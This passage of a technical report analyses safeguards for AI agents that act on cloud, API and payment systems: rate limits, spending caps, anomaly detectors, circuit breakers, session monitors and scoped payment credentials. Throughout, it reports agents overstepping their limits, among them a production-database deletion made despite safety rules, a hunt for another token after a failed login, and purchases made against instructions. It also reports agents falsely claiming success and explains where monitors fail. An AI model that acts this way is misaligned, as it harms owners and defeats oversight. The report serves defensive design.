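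A retry budget, which limits retries to a fraction of all traffic, did work. Jarmak (2026) explains in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that limiting the retries of each call is not enough, because when many calls fail together, each can use its full allowance. Zhang and Wang set the budget at 10% of first attempts over the previous minute. That holds the load to about 1.1 × 0.6 = 0.66 of capacity, and service returned on all three models. On the model they studied most closely, the server eventually delivered 82–85% of the calls made two minutes or more after the surge.

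With the budget, slightly more than half of the calls made during the surge got an answer, about the same as with no control. Attaching each retry to the work already under way for the same call got every call answered, although nearly half of the answers came late. A late answer is usually better than none for an agent that cannot continue without one.

Admission control intervenes earlier, determining whether a call is sent. Kosorin and colleagues built a gate that checks every call against token buckets shared by all the customers' jobs. While a job waits, another takes its place.

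| Result with six customers | Ordinary retries | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests refused with 429 | 23.2% | 4.1% |
| Fairness index (1 = all get the same fraction of their due share) | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Successful requests per second | 55.5 | 49.6 |

The gate made service fairer but reduced throughput by about a tenth. The simulated API did not count refused requests towards its limit, so ordinary retries would probably waste more of the limit on a real API. If the gate's shared records become unavailable, calls go through unchecked, which keeps customers working but removes the protection during a fault.

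The evidence for *HIVEMIND* is weaker. Agyemang and colleagues built this scheduler after three of eleven coding agents sharing one API key died from connection errors, and they believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures. In simulations with ten or more agents, 73% to 100% of the agents failed without the scheduler and at most 18% failed with it. But each simulated agent stopped for good at its first unrecoverable error, whereas common client libraries retry, so the comparison overstates the scheduler's benefit. The eleven-agent scenario also produced two failures in one test of the full system and none in another, so small differences are hard to interpret. Removing the scheduler's retries caused seven of the eleven agents to fail, which is a large enough difference to indicate that coordinated retries help agents survive, even though uncoordinated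 retries can bring a service down.

### Limits by type of action

Platforms can tie limits more closely to the risk of harm by counting different actions separately. Azure has separate buckets for reads, writes and deletes. AWS has special buckets for starting and terminating servers that count the servers affected as well as the requests, as described in AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*. The last two columns below show B + rt calculated from the published figures. Other limits on the same platforms may take effect first.

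| Action | Bucket size | Refill per second | Most in one minute | Most in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting Azure resources | 200 | 10 | 800 | 288,200 |
| Starting new EC2 servers | 1,000 | 2 | 1,120 | 58,600 |
| Terminating EC2 servers | 1,000 | 20 | 2,200 | 577,000 |

A customer can terminate servers ten times as fast as it can start them. This makes sense for protecting capacity, since new servers use it up and terminated ones free it, but a limit meant to protect against a mistaken agent should be stricter on termination. Azure's older limits also favored deletion, allowing 15,000 deletes an hour but only 1,200 writes. The system that Microsoft began introducing in 2024 gives deletes and writes equal buckets, but both limits are higher than before.

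A limit over a short period works better when combined with one over a longer period. GitHub generally allows 80 content-creating requests a minute but no more than 500 an hour, according to *Rate limits for the REST API*. At 80 a minute, an agent could create 38,400 comments or issues in eight hours. The hourly limit reduces that to about 4,000.

A customer that knows its own needs could set a much lower limit. A company that deletes two databases a month could allow its agent one deletion a day, so an agent that wrongly decided to clear out 50 databases overnight would delete only one or two. A platform can't impose such a limit on everyone, because some customers create and delete thousands of test servers every day. Zhu and colleagues recommend quotas for each tool and each customer, which would allow for these differences, although their specification does not measure how much harm the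 quotas prevent.

The effect of a rate limit also depends on which requests the platform counts together. Azure gives each service principal, the identity a program uses to log in, its own allowance and caps the whole subscription at fifteen times that amount. Twenty agents under one identity share one allowance. Giving each agent its own identity makes their actions easier to trace, but it also lets them delete up to fifteen times as much in total.

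Another approach is to count some requests more heavily than others. For some of its limits, GitHub counts a GraphQL query, which reads data, as one point and a mutation, which writes it, as five. But adding a thumbs-up to a comment and deleting a branch of code are both mutations, so each counts as five. Kosorin and colleagues found that the choice of what to count matters a lot. When the amount of text overloaded their simulated API, a version of their gate that counted only requests had 38% of them refused, compared with about 6% for the version that also measured text.

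### Spending caps

Some kinds of harm are better measured in money than in requests. In one incident that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, a developer asked Claude Code to set up Azure infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent did not check how much data there was or what the options cost. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and created duplicate web services and storage accounts, but did not warn the developer about the price. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for infrastructure that should have cost about $30.

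Setting up the database takes very few requests, so it would not have triggered any rate limit. The database cost $375 a month, or about $12.50 a day, so a monthly spending cap of $50 would have taken effect after four days. An email alert at $50 might also have worked if the developer had read it.

If a cap only sends alerts, spending continues until somebody responds. Automatic suspension stops the spending, but it also stops everything else the account pays for. That is acceptable for a test project, but suspending a shop's main account could cost more than the overspending. Giving the agent a separate account with its own cap avoids most of this. The agent's credential must not be able to raise the cap, or a single API call could remove the protection. For example, an advertising agent that is allowed to set its own daily budget needs a cap on the whole account that only a person can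 change.

Agents also cost money to run, because their owners pay for every call to the model. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets from 2023 to 2026, drawn from public GitHub issues about 21 software frameworks. A retry loop that costs a few cents per attempt can run up thousands of dollars in charges before anyone notices. Like the incidents collected by Al Hasan and Biswas, these cases show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

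Khan argues that most existing protections react too late. Some send an alert after the money is spent, and others stop the agent only after it has paid for a call that pushed its total past a threshold. The alternative is to reserve money before each call. The program estimates the most the call could cost and refuses it if that exceeds the remaining budget. Otherwise, it reserves that amount and returns the unused part afterwards. In one of Khan's tests, this kept all 30 runs within the cap, while all 30 runs of the unprotected version exceeded it.

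Reservation also has problems. Khan's default estimates set aside four to six times what calls actually cost, so an agent may have to stop with most of its budget unspent. For models that charge for hidden reasoning, the estimate can instead be too low. If several agents share a budget, each may check the balance before any of them has paid. Five agents that each see $10 remaining and spend $8 will spend $40 in total. In Khan's experiments, agents that checked the balance this way overspent in all 30 runs, while a counter that only one agent could use at a time prevented overspending in all 30.

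A budget for model calls would not have prevented the Azure bill, because most of the cost arose long after the agent had finished. *HIVEMIND* warns an agent at 85% of its token budget, then saves its state and stops it at 100%, but stopping an agent does not shut down a database it has already created. An owner therefore needs one cap on what the agent spends while running and another on the account where it creates things.

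### Quantity and meaning

Rate limits and spending caps are good at containing an agent stuck in a loop, because they limit the requests and spending that a loop generates. They can also reduce the extent of a repeated mistake, provided somebody notices in time. If an agent starts deleting 5,000 customer records one by one at 60 writes a minute, and a person stops it after ten minutes, it will have deleted 600. Under Azure's limit for deletes, it would have finished in eight minutes. A rate limit gives no protection if the platform lets one call delete all 5,000 records.

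Spending caps also do little to prevent destructive actions, which are usually free. Deleting a database tends to lower the monthly bill, so the most damaging calls move an account further from its cap. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, uses budgets to limit how much permitted work an agent may do and a separate check to decide what is permitted.

*Rethinking API Access in the Age of AI Agents*, an article by Sechrist on the website of the API software company WunderGraph, argues that rate limits manage load and that an agent's calls can be risky even when the traffic looks normal. Sechrist proposes "harm limiting", in which an API labels the data it returns as, for example, for internal use only or needing review before anyone acts on it. The argument about rate limits is sound, but the labels mainly address what agents do with data they have read. Sechrist acknowledges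 that no common standard for such labels exists. They would also work only if the model followed them, and the PocketOS agent deleted the database even though it had been given written safety rules.

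## Anomaly detection and the time it leaves to respond

A rate limit counts requests, whether or not they are unusual. An anomaly detector compares them with the past behaviour of the account or credential that sent them, and raises an alert when the difference is large enough. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, traces the idea to a report by James P. Anderson, who wanted to catch intruders using somebody else's login. Anderson suggested searching a computer's logs for activity outside normal hours, at an abnormal frequency, or involving abnormal programs or data. Many detectors still look mainly for stolen logins, but an agent that makes a mistake is usually using access its owner gave it.

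### From log entry to alert

CloudTrail, the logging service on Amazon's cloud, records the API calls that an account's users, scripts and agents make, and includes a fairly simple anomaly detector called Insights. CloudTrail separates management events, such as starting a server, from data events, such as deleting a stored file. Insights analysed only management events until November 2025, when AWS extended it to data events and gave a surge in file deletions as an example of what it could now detect (AWS, 2025). Before then, an agent could have emptied a storage folder file by file without triggering Insights.

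Insights then needs a baseline, which is the typical number of calls per minute for one type of call in one region of one account. According to AWS's *Costs for Insights events*, it calculates this from the previous 28 days of events when a customer turns it on, and recalculates it every day from the latest 28 days. Insights compares each new minute's count of write calls with the baseline, and does the same for calls that return errors.

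A textbook way to score such a count x is to subtract the average μ and divide by the standard deviation σ, which measures how much the count usually varies:

z = (x − μ) / σ

If an account averages four deletions a minute with a standard deviation of two, a minute with 12 deletions is four standard deviations above the average. A detector with a threshold of three standard deviations would raise an alert, but one with a threshold of five would not. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful activity but also flags more harmless activity.

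The alert still has to reach somebody. AWS's *Viewing Insights events for trails with the console* describes a page that lists the normal and unusual rates, the time the change began, and up to five of the identities responsible. To get a notification, a customer has to connect the log to a second service. Otherwise, nobody sees the alert until they open the page.

GuardDuty, a security service on the same cloud, can flag a single call. According to AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types*, its machine-learning model evaluates every request by factors such as who sent it, where it came from and which call it was. By default, GuardDuty gives high severity to abnormal calls that tamper with data, including deletions. If PocketOS had used its token only for web domains, the volume deletion would have been the token's first call of that kind, and a detector like this might have flagged it, but the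 alert would have arrived after the volume was gone.

### Why most alerts are false

Harmful calls are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose that a share π of all calls is harmful, and that the detector flags a share d of the harmful calls and a share f of the harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is then

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one call in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 99% of harmful calls but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In ten million calls, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alerts would be real.

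Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the thing it tests for is. Axelsson imagined a small office network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that flagged all 20 would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. If it flagged only 70% of the intrusion records at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alerts would still be real. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even with perfect detection. Whether an alert is worth reading therefore depends far more on the false-positive rate than on how many intrusions the detector misses.

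A company whose agents make a million calls a day would get about 1,010 alerts from the detector in the first example, ten of them real. Reading them at five minutes each would take 84 hours. Axelsson expected that a security officer who got mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all, even with enough time to investigate each one.

A company can improve these odds by applying the detector only to dangerous calls. If one call in 1,000 is a deletion, and all the harmful calls are deletions, then one deletion in 100 is harmful. With the same detector, 91% of alerts would then be real. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because harmless deletions are more likely to look suspicious than harmless reads. But even with a false-positive rate of 1%, half of the alerts would be real. The drawback is that the detector would miss every other kind of harm, such as a bad change to an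 advertising budget.

### What agents do to a baseline

A baseline is useful only if the past resembles the present, but an agent's work changes with each instruction. It may answer questions for three days and then move 5,000 records in an afternoon because its owner asked it to. Suppose an agent makes 700 deletions in one ten-minute clean-up each week. That averages about one deletion every 14 minutes over the week, so the next clean-up runs at a thousand times the baseline.

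Predictable automation already causes false alerts of this kind. When AWS introduced Insights, the alert in its demonstration came from autoscaling, which starts extra servers automatically. Somebody had to open the log entries to confirm nothing was wrong. With an agent, the reviewer may also have to find out what the owner asked it to do, which the platform's log doesn't show.

A repeated mistake can become part of the baseline. If an agent wrongly deletes 40 customer records every night, the first night may raise an alert, but after four weeks every night in the baseline includes the deletions. Insights also flags drops in activity, so fixing the agent could then raise an alert.

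A baseline for a whole account can hide one agent's mistakes. If a test system in the account deletes a thousand servers an hour, 50 mistaken deletions would hardly change the total. Microsoft offers a separate baseline for each agent in Entra, its system for managing logins. Entra flags an agent that signs in more often than usual, contacts a resource it doesn't normally use, or tries and fails to reach one it has no permission for. Microsoft presents these as possible signs of an attack, but the last two could also come from an agent that was refused access and is looking for another way in. Separate baselines work only if each agent has its own identity, and an agent created for a single job may finish before it has any history to compare its behaviour with.

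Harmful activity can also consist entirely of normal operations. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector meant to catch agents that leak stored information by email after an attack. The detector also flagged harmless sessions whenever the agent recalled something from memory before sending a message. An agent that looked up a deadline and emailed its team performed the same operations as one that leaked data, and only the recipient's address differed. Similarly, a request to delete a test volume can differ from a request to delete the production volume only in the identifier. If the agent deletes test volumes every day from its usual server and with the same credential, neither the frequency nor the sender of the harmful request is abnormal.

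### The time budget

Even a correct alert takes time to produce and more time to act on, and the agent goes on working meanwhile. If it makes harmful calls at a steady rate,

harmful actions completed = action rate × (detection time + response time)

An agent that makes five harmful writes a second completes 5 × 120 = 600 of them if detecting the problem takes one minute and revoking the credential takes another.

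A detector that reads log files cannot analyse an event until its log entry arrives. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured this delay in the accounts of Tracebit, a security company. CloudTrail took about two and a half minutes on average to deliver an event to storage, and slightly more than five minutes for the slowest 1%. The longest delay was over 16 hours. At five writes a second, an agent would complete about 750 writes during the average delay. These figures come from one company in 2023, and Cox did not measure CloudTrail's other delivery routes.

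Some detectors are much slower by design. Microsoft calculates all its detections for agents "offline", after the agent has signed in, and warns that they can take up to 48 hours to appear in its reports. Railway now gives customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, so an alert that took the full time would arrive just as that period ended.

The delays below are illustrations, but they show how quickly response time comes to dominate.

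| Time until the agent stops | Writes at 1 a second | Writes at 5 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds: software suspends the credential | 10 | 50 |
| 2 minutes: a person is already watching | 120 | 600 |
| 20 minutes: 5 for the log and 15 for a person to investigate | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| 8 hours: the alert arrives overnight | 28,800 | 144,000 |

Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI did not find out until about a week later, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

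A rate limit of one write per second would cut the harmful writes from 600 to 120, which may be more worthwhile than getting a faster detector.

The formula assumes that harm builds up over many calls. A detector that works from logs can flag a call only after it is complete, so when a single call is irreversible, cutting the delay from two minutes to two seconds prevents none of the damage. An alert can still help the owner begin repairs sooner, stop further mistakes, or use an undo period if the platform has one.

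### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically suspends a credential when a signal crosses a threshold, which can cut the response time to seconds at any hour. Entra has a version for agents, in which detections contribute to a risk level of low, medium or high, and a Microsoft-managed policy automatically blocks agents at high risk. An administrator can also set an agent's risk to high by marking it as compromised. The block may follow the signal quickly, but the total delay can still be long because the signal comes from the same offline detections.

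A wrong suspension has a cost too. Let p be the share of alerts that are real, H the harm that a correct suspension prevents, and C the cost of a wrong one. Automatic suspension is worthwhile on average only if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or

H > C × (1 − p) / p

When 1% of alerts are real, a correct suspension has to prevent about 100 times as much harm as a wrong one causes. If each wrong suspension costs $500 in interrupted work, each correct one must save about $50,000. When half of the alerts are real, each correct one only needs to save $500. A suspension can prevent only harm that is still to come, so it may prevent none if the harm comes from a single irreversible call that has already gone through.

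False alarms also disrupt agents' work more than people's. When a person's sign-in looks risky, Entra can require a second proof of identity or a new password, and a legitimate user is back at work in a minute or so. An agent generally can't do this alone, so an administrator has to investigate and clear the alert while the agent's job may be half finished. If several agents and scripts share the credential, suspending it stops all of them.

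*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers the same dilemma for human users. Acting on every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals. Waiting can provide more evidence, but an agent making five writes a second makes 300 more each minute.

A platform could lower C with a more limited suspension, such as blocking only deletions and payments for ten minutes while letting the agent continue reading. If a wrong suspension of that kind costs $5 instead of $500, and only 1% of suspensions are correct, the policy is worthwhile whenever a correct suspension saves more than about $500.

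Suspending a credential doesn't stop the agent that uses it. The PocketOS agent responded to a failed login by finding another token, and an agent that loses its credential halfway through a task might do the same. The owner therefore needs a breaker that also halts the program running the agent, which the platform usually can't do.

### Detectors that judge whole sessions

Many newer detectors score an agent's whole session, the series of tool calls it makes during a task, because one call often reveals little. In *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026), detectors that read only a prompt or a single step reached an F1 score of at most 0.26. (F1 combines the share of alerts that are real with the share of bad cases caught, and 1 is perfect.) A detector that read three consecutive turns did better, and one using features of the whole session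 did best. Like most of the research, this study concerns agents that an attacker has manipulated, so its results apply only indirectly to agents that make their own mistakes.

Published scores for these detectors tend to hide the base-rate problem. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases in eleven evaluations. They then tested several detectors on simulated sessions and calculated how many alerts would be real if 2% of sessions were hijacked. AUROC in the table is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen hijacked session above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

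| Detector | AUROC | Hijacked sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Alerts that are real at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of tools used and general behaviour | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network reading the sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck, a released monitor, with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
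| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The first detector has a respectable AUROC, but if one session in 50 had a problem, it would raise 12 false alerts for every real one. That is a high rate of problems. If the rate were one in 1,000, only 0.4% of the detector's alerts would be real.

The neural network's advantage depended on familiar tool names. When the researchers hid all the tool names it had learned, it flagged 73.7% of harmless sessions instead of 4.5%. Training it with some names randomly hidden largely solved this problem. However, none of the trained detectors did better than chance on a second set of sessions from a different benchmark. One detector that read the full text had been almost perfect on the first set, apparently because of quirks in how a model had generated the data. For example, the token "2026" was common in harmless sessions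 and rare in hijacked ones.

AlignmentCheck, which asks a language model whether each action serves the user's goal, did work on the second set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were attacks, about a third of its alerts would be real. This is the study's most encouraging result for a detector facing unfamiliar tools, although the monitor's developer had evaluated its instructions on the same benchmark.

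Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false reports of success by agents that were not under attack, such as a refund that an airline agent announces but the database doesn't show. Advani found 616 such reports in 9,876 simulated customer-service sessions. A simple classifier trained on word patterns caught 72% of them by flagging a tenth of the sessions, and half of its flags were correct. The best of five language models acting as judges caught 13% with the same number of flags. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had finished the job. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and current models may make this mistake less often.

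A larger share of the classifier's flags would also be wrong if false reports were rarer. They made up about 7% of the sessions it had to sort. At 1%, with the same detection and false-positive rates, only about 12% of its flags would be correct. The classifier also transferred poorly between airline and retail sessions until Advani gave it 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new setting. For important tasks, Advani recommends checking the agent's claim against the state of the system, such as by looking for the airline refund in the database.

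Long sessions are harder still. *AgentDoG2* (2026) includes a test of 1,000 simulated sessions averaging 49 tool calls, some with an attacker and some in which the agent exceeds its authority unprompted. The most accurate of the paper's five main models classified 81% correctly. Qwen3Guard, a general safety model, scored 60% without catching any of the unsafe sessions, so 81% is a weaker result than it appears. Speed is no longer the main obstacle, since a faster group of AgentDoG models needed only 0.5 to 2.5 seconds per long session.

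If a detector waits for the session to end, even an instant result comes after the last harmful call. For this reason, *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes its detector as a tool for audits and investigations. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) instead uses the internal activity of a language model to score a session as it runs. In one test case, a patient asked an agent to optimize the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changed the stimulation on its own despite reports of headaches and muscle twitching. The score had crossed the alarm threshold as soon as the patient made the request, before the agent had acted. An alarm that early leaves time to prevent the harm, but it would also stop an agent that was about to refuse or consult a doctor.

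## Fraud controls when an agent pays

Online card payments go through a check before they take effect, which the volume deletion at PocketOS did not. The shop, its payment processor and the customer's bank can each refuse a purchase within seconds, and the customer can dispute it for weeks afterwards. These controls are designed to catch people using somebody else's card, and they do much less when an agent uses its owner's card to buy the wrong thing.

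### One payment, from checkout to dispute

*Agentic commerce means detecting fraud with less data*, an article by Riskified, which sells fraud detection, sorts the data available at an online checkout into three kinds. Interaction data covers the customer's device, connection, location and behaviour on the page. Customer data includes the name, email address, phone number and postal address. Order data includes the products, quantities and discount codes. Software can also compare signals, such as whether the device's time zone fits the country of its IP address.

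Unlike rate limits, velocity rules count payment attempts by card, device or address. A shop might refuse a card after five attempts in ten minutes, or flag a device that has tried four different cards in an hour. Shops use these rules because thieves test stolen card numbers in quick succession.

A machine-learning model combines the signals into a risk score, which can be read as the probability p that the payment is fraudulent. If the shop gains M from a genuine sale and loses L on a fraudulent one, approving the payment is worthwhile on average when (1 − p)M is greater than pL, or

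p < M / (M + L)

If the headphones cost the shop $80, then M is $20 and L is $80, so the shop should approve the order as long as p is below 20%. A real shop would also count dispute fees, which lower that limit, and the future sales it loses when it wrongly turns a buyer away, which raise it.

For payments in between, the shop can demand more proof, usually through 3D Secure, in which the customer's bank asks for a code or a confirmation in its app. *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026* (Krauss, 2026) describes a version from the payment processor Stripe that interrupts the customer only when a payment looks unusual. By Stripe's own figures, it cut fraud by over 30% on eligible transactions.

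The bank that issued the card separately decides whether to approve the payment. If the bank approves it and the customer later disputes the charge, the bank can start a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop unless the shop shows that the charge was valid.

### Which signals survive

An agent may order through a shop's API, where there is no typing or mouse movement to analyse. It may also use a browser on its provider's server, in which case the shop sees a device and location that aren't the customer's. The table draws mainly on Ravelin's *Safeguarding agentic commerce* (2026) and SEON's *Why Agentic Checkout Moves Retail Fraud Detection Back to the Identity Layer*, both from fraud detection vendors.

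| Signal | When an agent pays | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, mouse movement, browsing | Disappears or misleads | An API order has none, and a browser shows the agent's behaviour |
| Device, IP address | Often disappears or misleads | Many agents run on their provider's server |
| Speed, number of attempts | Misleads | Legitimate agents also work fast and retry |
| Account at the shop | Often disappears | Guest checkout is the easiest route for an agent |
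| Email address, phone number | Survives | They belong to the customer |
| Billing and delivery addresses | Survives | The shop still has to charge a card and send the goods |
| Items, order value | Survives | The order itself contains them |

SEON and Ravelin disagree about whether agents affect device signals. SEON says that agents leave device history and IP risk unchanged. That may be true when the agent runs on the customer's own laptop, but Ravelin is surely right that a hosted agent hides both. Card networks can supply some of the missing information, because customers provide data about their own device when they set up a payment passkey, a key they unlock with a fingerprint or face scan.

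An agent's browsing doesn't look much like a traditional bot's either. Ravelin found that Perplexity's Comet browser paused for long periods and sometimes clicked the wrong thing, as a person might, but scrolled and moved the cursor jerkily.

Velocity rules have a similar problem. According to SEON, one device trying many cards in a short time is a typical sign of card testing, but a server that shops for thousands of customers produces the same pattern. In *Agentic Commerce*, an article on the website of the Merchant Risk Council, a trade body, Thoma (2026) writes that rapid retries and tiny transactions no longer separate abuse from ordinary business. Thoma works for AtData, which sells email-based identity checks, and recommends relying more on email history.

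### Legitimate purchases declined

A misleading signal distorts the score more than a missing one. Suppose 1% of orders like the one for headphones are fraudulent, or odds of 1 to 99. A familiar device and ordinary behaviour might divide those odds by ten, reducing the risk to about 0.1%. Without those signals, the risk stays at 1% and the shop still accepts the order. But if the shop's model has learned that automation is 30 times as common in fraudulent orders as in genuine ones, the odds rise to 30 to 99, a risk of 23%. This exceeds the 20% limit, so the shop rejects the order even though the customer is genuine.

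Asking for more proof helps only if the customer is there to give it. An agent can't supply a fingerprint, and an order it places at three in the morning will probably fail before the customer wakes up. The agent may then try another card, as a thief would. European law requires strong customer authentication for many payments. Suresh, who leads work on agent payments at the processor Worldpay, warns in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that this requirement can stop an agent's payment from completing.

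A customer who hands a logged-in session to an agent can also look like the victim of an account takeover, because the account suddenly becomes active from a distant server. Ravelin advises shops to review their location and device rules for this reason. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), which announced a payment service for agents, asks websites to make sure they don't block agents by accident. Some retailers deliberately ban agents altogether. None of these companies gives a measured rate of wrongly declined agent purchases, so the size of the problem is unknown.

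### Mistaken purchases approved

Fraud controls estimate whether the payer is entitled to use the card, but they have no data on whether the customer wanted the purchase. If the customer's own agent orders the wrong headphones, the card, email address and delivery address are all genuine, so the risk score is low. The signals that still work when an agent pays are mostly those that identify the customer, and better identity checks would make the mistaken order more likely to pass.

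The controls may also miss an agent that buys the same thing twice, for example because it never received a reply to its first order. A velocity rule might catch two identical orders placed a minute apart at one shop, but probably not a second order placed at a different shop.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), an article by the researcher Aashis Luitel, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The shop records an order from the user's account, the payment service records a charge, and the agent provider records the instruction. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The shop accepts a valid access token that the user may have approved weeks earlier for shopping in general, but the instruction not to buy never leaves the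 agent provider's systems.

Even GPT-6 Astra still made some unauthorized transactions in OpenAI's workplace tests when it had instructions to ask for approval.

### Credentials limited by seller, amount and time

A shop can't see what the customer told the agent, but the payment company can refuse a charge that exceeds limits attached to the credential. Stripe's shared payment tokens work this way, as described in Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*:

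1. The application running the agent collects the customer's payment details, which stay in its Stripe account.
2. For each order, it creates a token for one seller, with a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time.
3. It sends the seller the token instead of the card number.
4. The seller uses the token to request payment from Stripe.
5. Stripe notifies both sides when the seller uses the token. The application can revoke it at any time before then.

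The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* lets one seller take up to $10 within 24 hours. Neither a thief nor an agent trying to spend it at another shop could do much with that token.

The amount limit is weaker protection against the agent's own mistakes, because in Stripe's process the agent sets the limit to match the order total. If it orders ten pairs of $100 headphones instead of one, the limit rises to $1,000. The limit restrains a mistaken agent only if someone else sets it, such as the customer, or if ordinary code enforces a maximum that the AI model can't change. Even then, it wouldn't catch an order for the wrong headphones if they cost the same as the right ones.

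Stripe can also send the seller risk scores with the token, covering the chance of a fraudulent dispute, card testing, a stolen card, a refusal by the bank, and use by a bot. None of them estimates whether the customer wanted the order. The payment details that Stripe copies to the seller leave out the customer's previous addresses and the result of the card's security-code check, and the scores partly make up for this.

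Some credentials are broader. A Stripe executive quoted in American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* describes tokens from Visa and Mastercard that an agent can use at any seller accepting agent payments. Stripe says these tokens are "scoped to the customer's intent", so how much they restrict the agent depends on how precisely somebody has written down that intent.

### Signed records of what the customer authorized

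Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which carries the customer's instructions to the shop and the payment companies in digitally signed documents. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if somebody has altered the document.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a signed authorization a mandate. When the customer is present, the shop signs a record of the items and prices. The agent then prepares a checkout mandate for the shop and a payment mandate for the payment companies. A trusted screen, which must run ordinary code and not a language model, shows the customer the final order to sign. The shop calculates a hash of the order, a short code that changes if any detail changes, and compares it with the one in the mandate. The agent therefore can't buy a different order from the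 one the customer saw.

If the customer will be away during the purchase, they first sign an "open" mandate containing constraints, an expiry time and the agent's public key. The agent later assembles an order and signs it with its key. The shop and the payment companies each check the order against the constraints that concern them, again in ordinary code. If the customer signed for one pair of headphones under $120, the shop would reject an order for ten. In the shirt example, the customer would not have signed a mandate to buy anything, so a shop that required one would have refused the sale.

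These checks can enforce only written constraints. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Goodwin, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that books flights that meet every stated preference but leave only one hour to clear customs, recheck the bags and board the next plane. The agent drafts the constraints from the customer's request, and AP2 doesn't specify how. If the agent misunderstands the request and the customer doesn't notice the error on the screen, the mistaken constraints still get a valid signature.

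To stop an agent from approving several orders under one authorization, AP2 forbids it from presenting another open mandate until it receives a signed rejection of the first. The specification makes the agent responsible for following this rule. A shop that receives a mandate may not be able to tell that the agent has just used it elsewhere, although a payment company handling both requests could notice.

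### How widely people use these schemes

Visa, Mastercard and American Express run their own programs to register or verify agents, issue them tokens and record what the cardholder approved. Visa also lets shops check signed web requests that identify an agent. The table relies largely on *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes for shops.

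| Scheme | What it adds | Use by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe's shared payment tokens | Limits on seller, amount and time | Marked "private preview" in Stripe's undated documentation; the lenders Affirm and Klarna said in March that they were using them |
| AP2 | Signed mandates | Specification still in development, now under the FIDO Alliance, a standards body |
| Verifiable Intent (Mastercard and Google) | Signed record linking the customer, the instruction and the action | Specification announced in March |
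| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Agent verification and tokens | Its connection service for businesses is in pilot with selected partners |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Registered agents with their own tokens | Expanded in September |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Customer's approval of each purchase | Open to US subscribers on the Pro plan since 13 November |

Little public data is available. Visa reported in December 2025 that its partners had completed hundreds of agent purchases in pilots, a tiny number compared with ordinary card traffic. OpenAI's earlier attempt at selling inside ChatGPT, Instant Checkout, struggled, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), and OpenAI has since discontinued it.

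In June 2026, Ravelin wrote that buying by fully autonomous agents with no human present "is not in use today". EMARKETER's *Visa will power agentic card payments on ChatGPT* called it "largely unavailable to consumers". With ChatGPT Wallet, the customer reviews the items, the total and the card before every purchase, then approves it with a check such as a fingerprint, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). The card network supplies a token only after this approval. OpenAI expects to let customers delegate purchases later within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

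But agents can also pay without the Wallet. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through any account the user connects, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026), when OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. The Wallet's fingerprint check doesn't protect against an order charged to a card that a shop already has on file. How often Dots complete such orders without asking is unknown, but Ravelin's statement is no longer safe to rely on.

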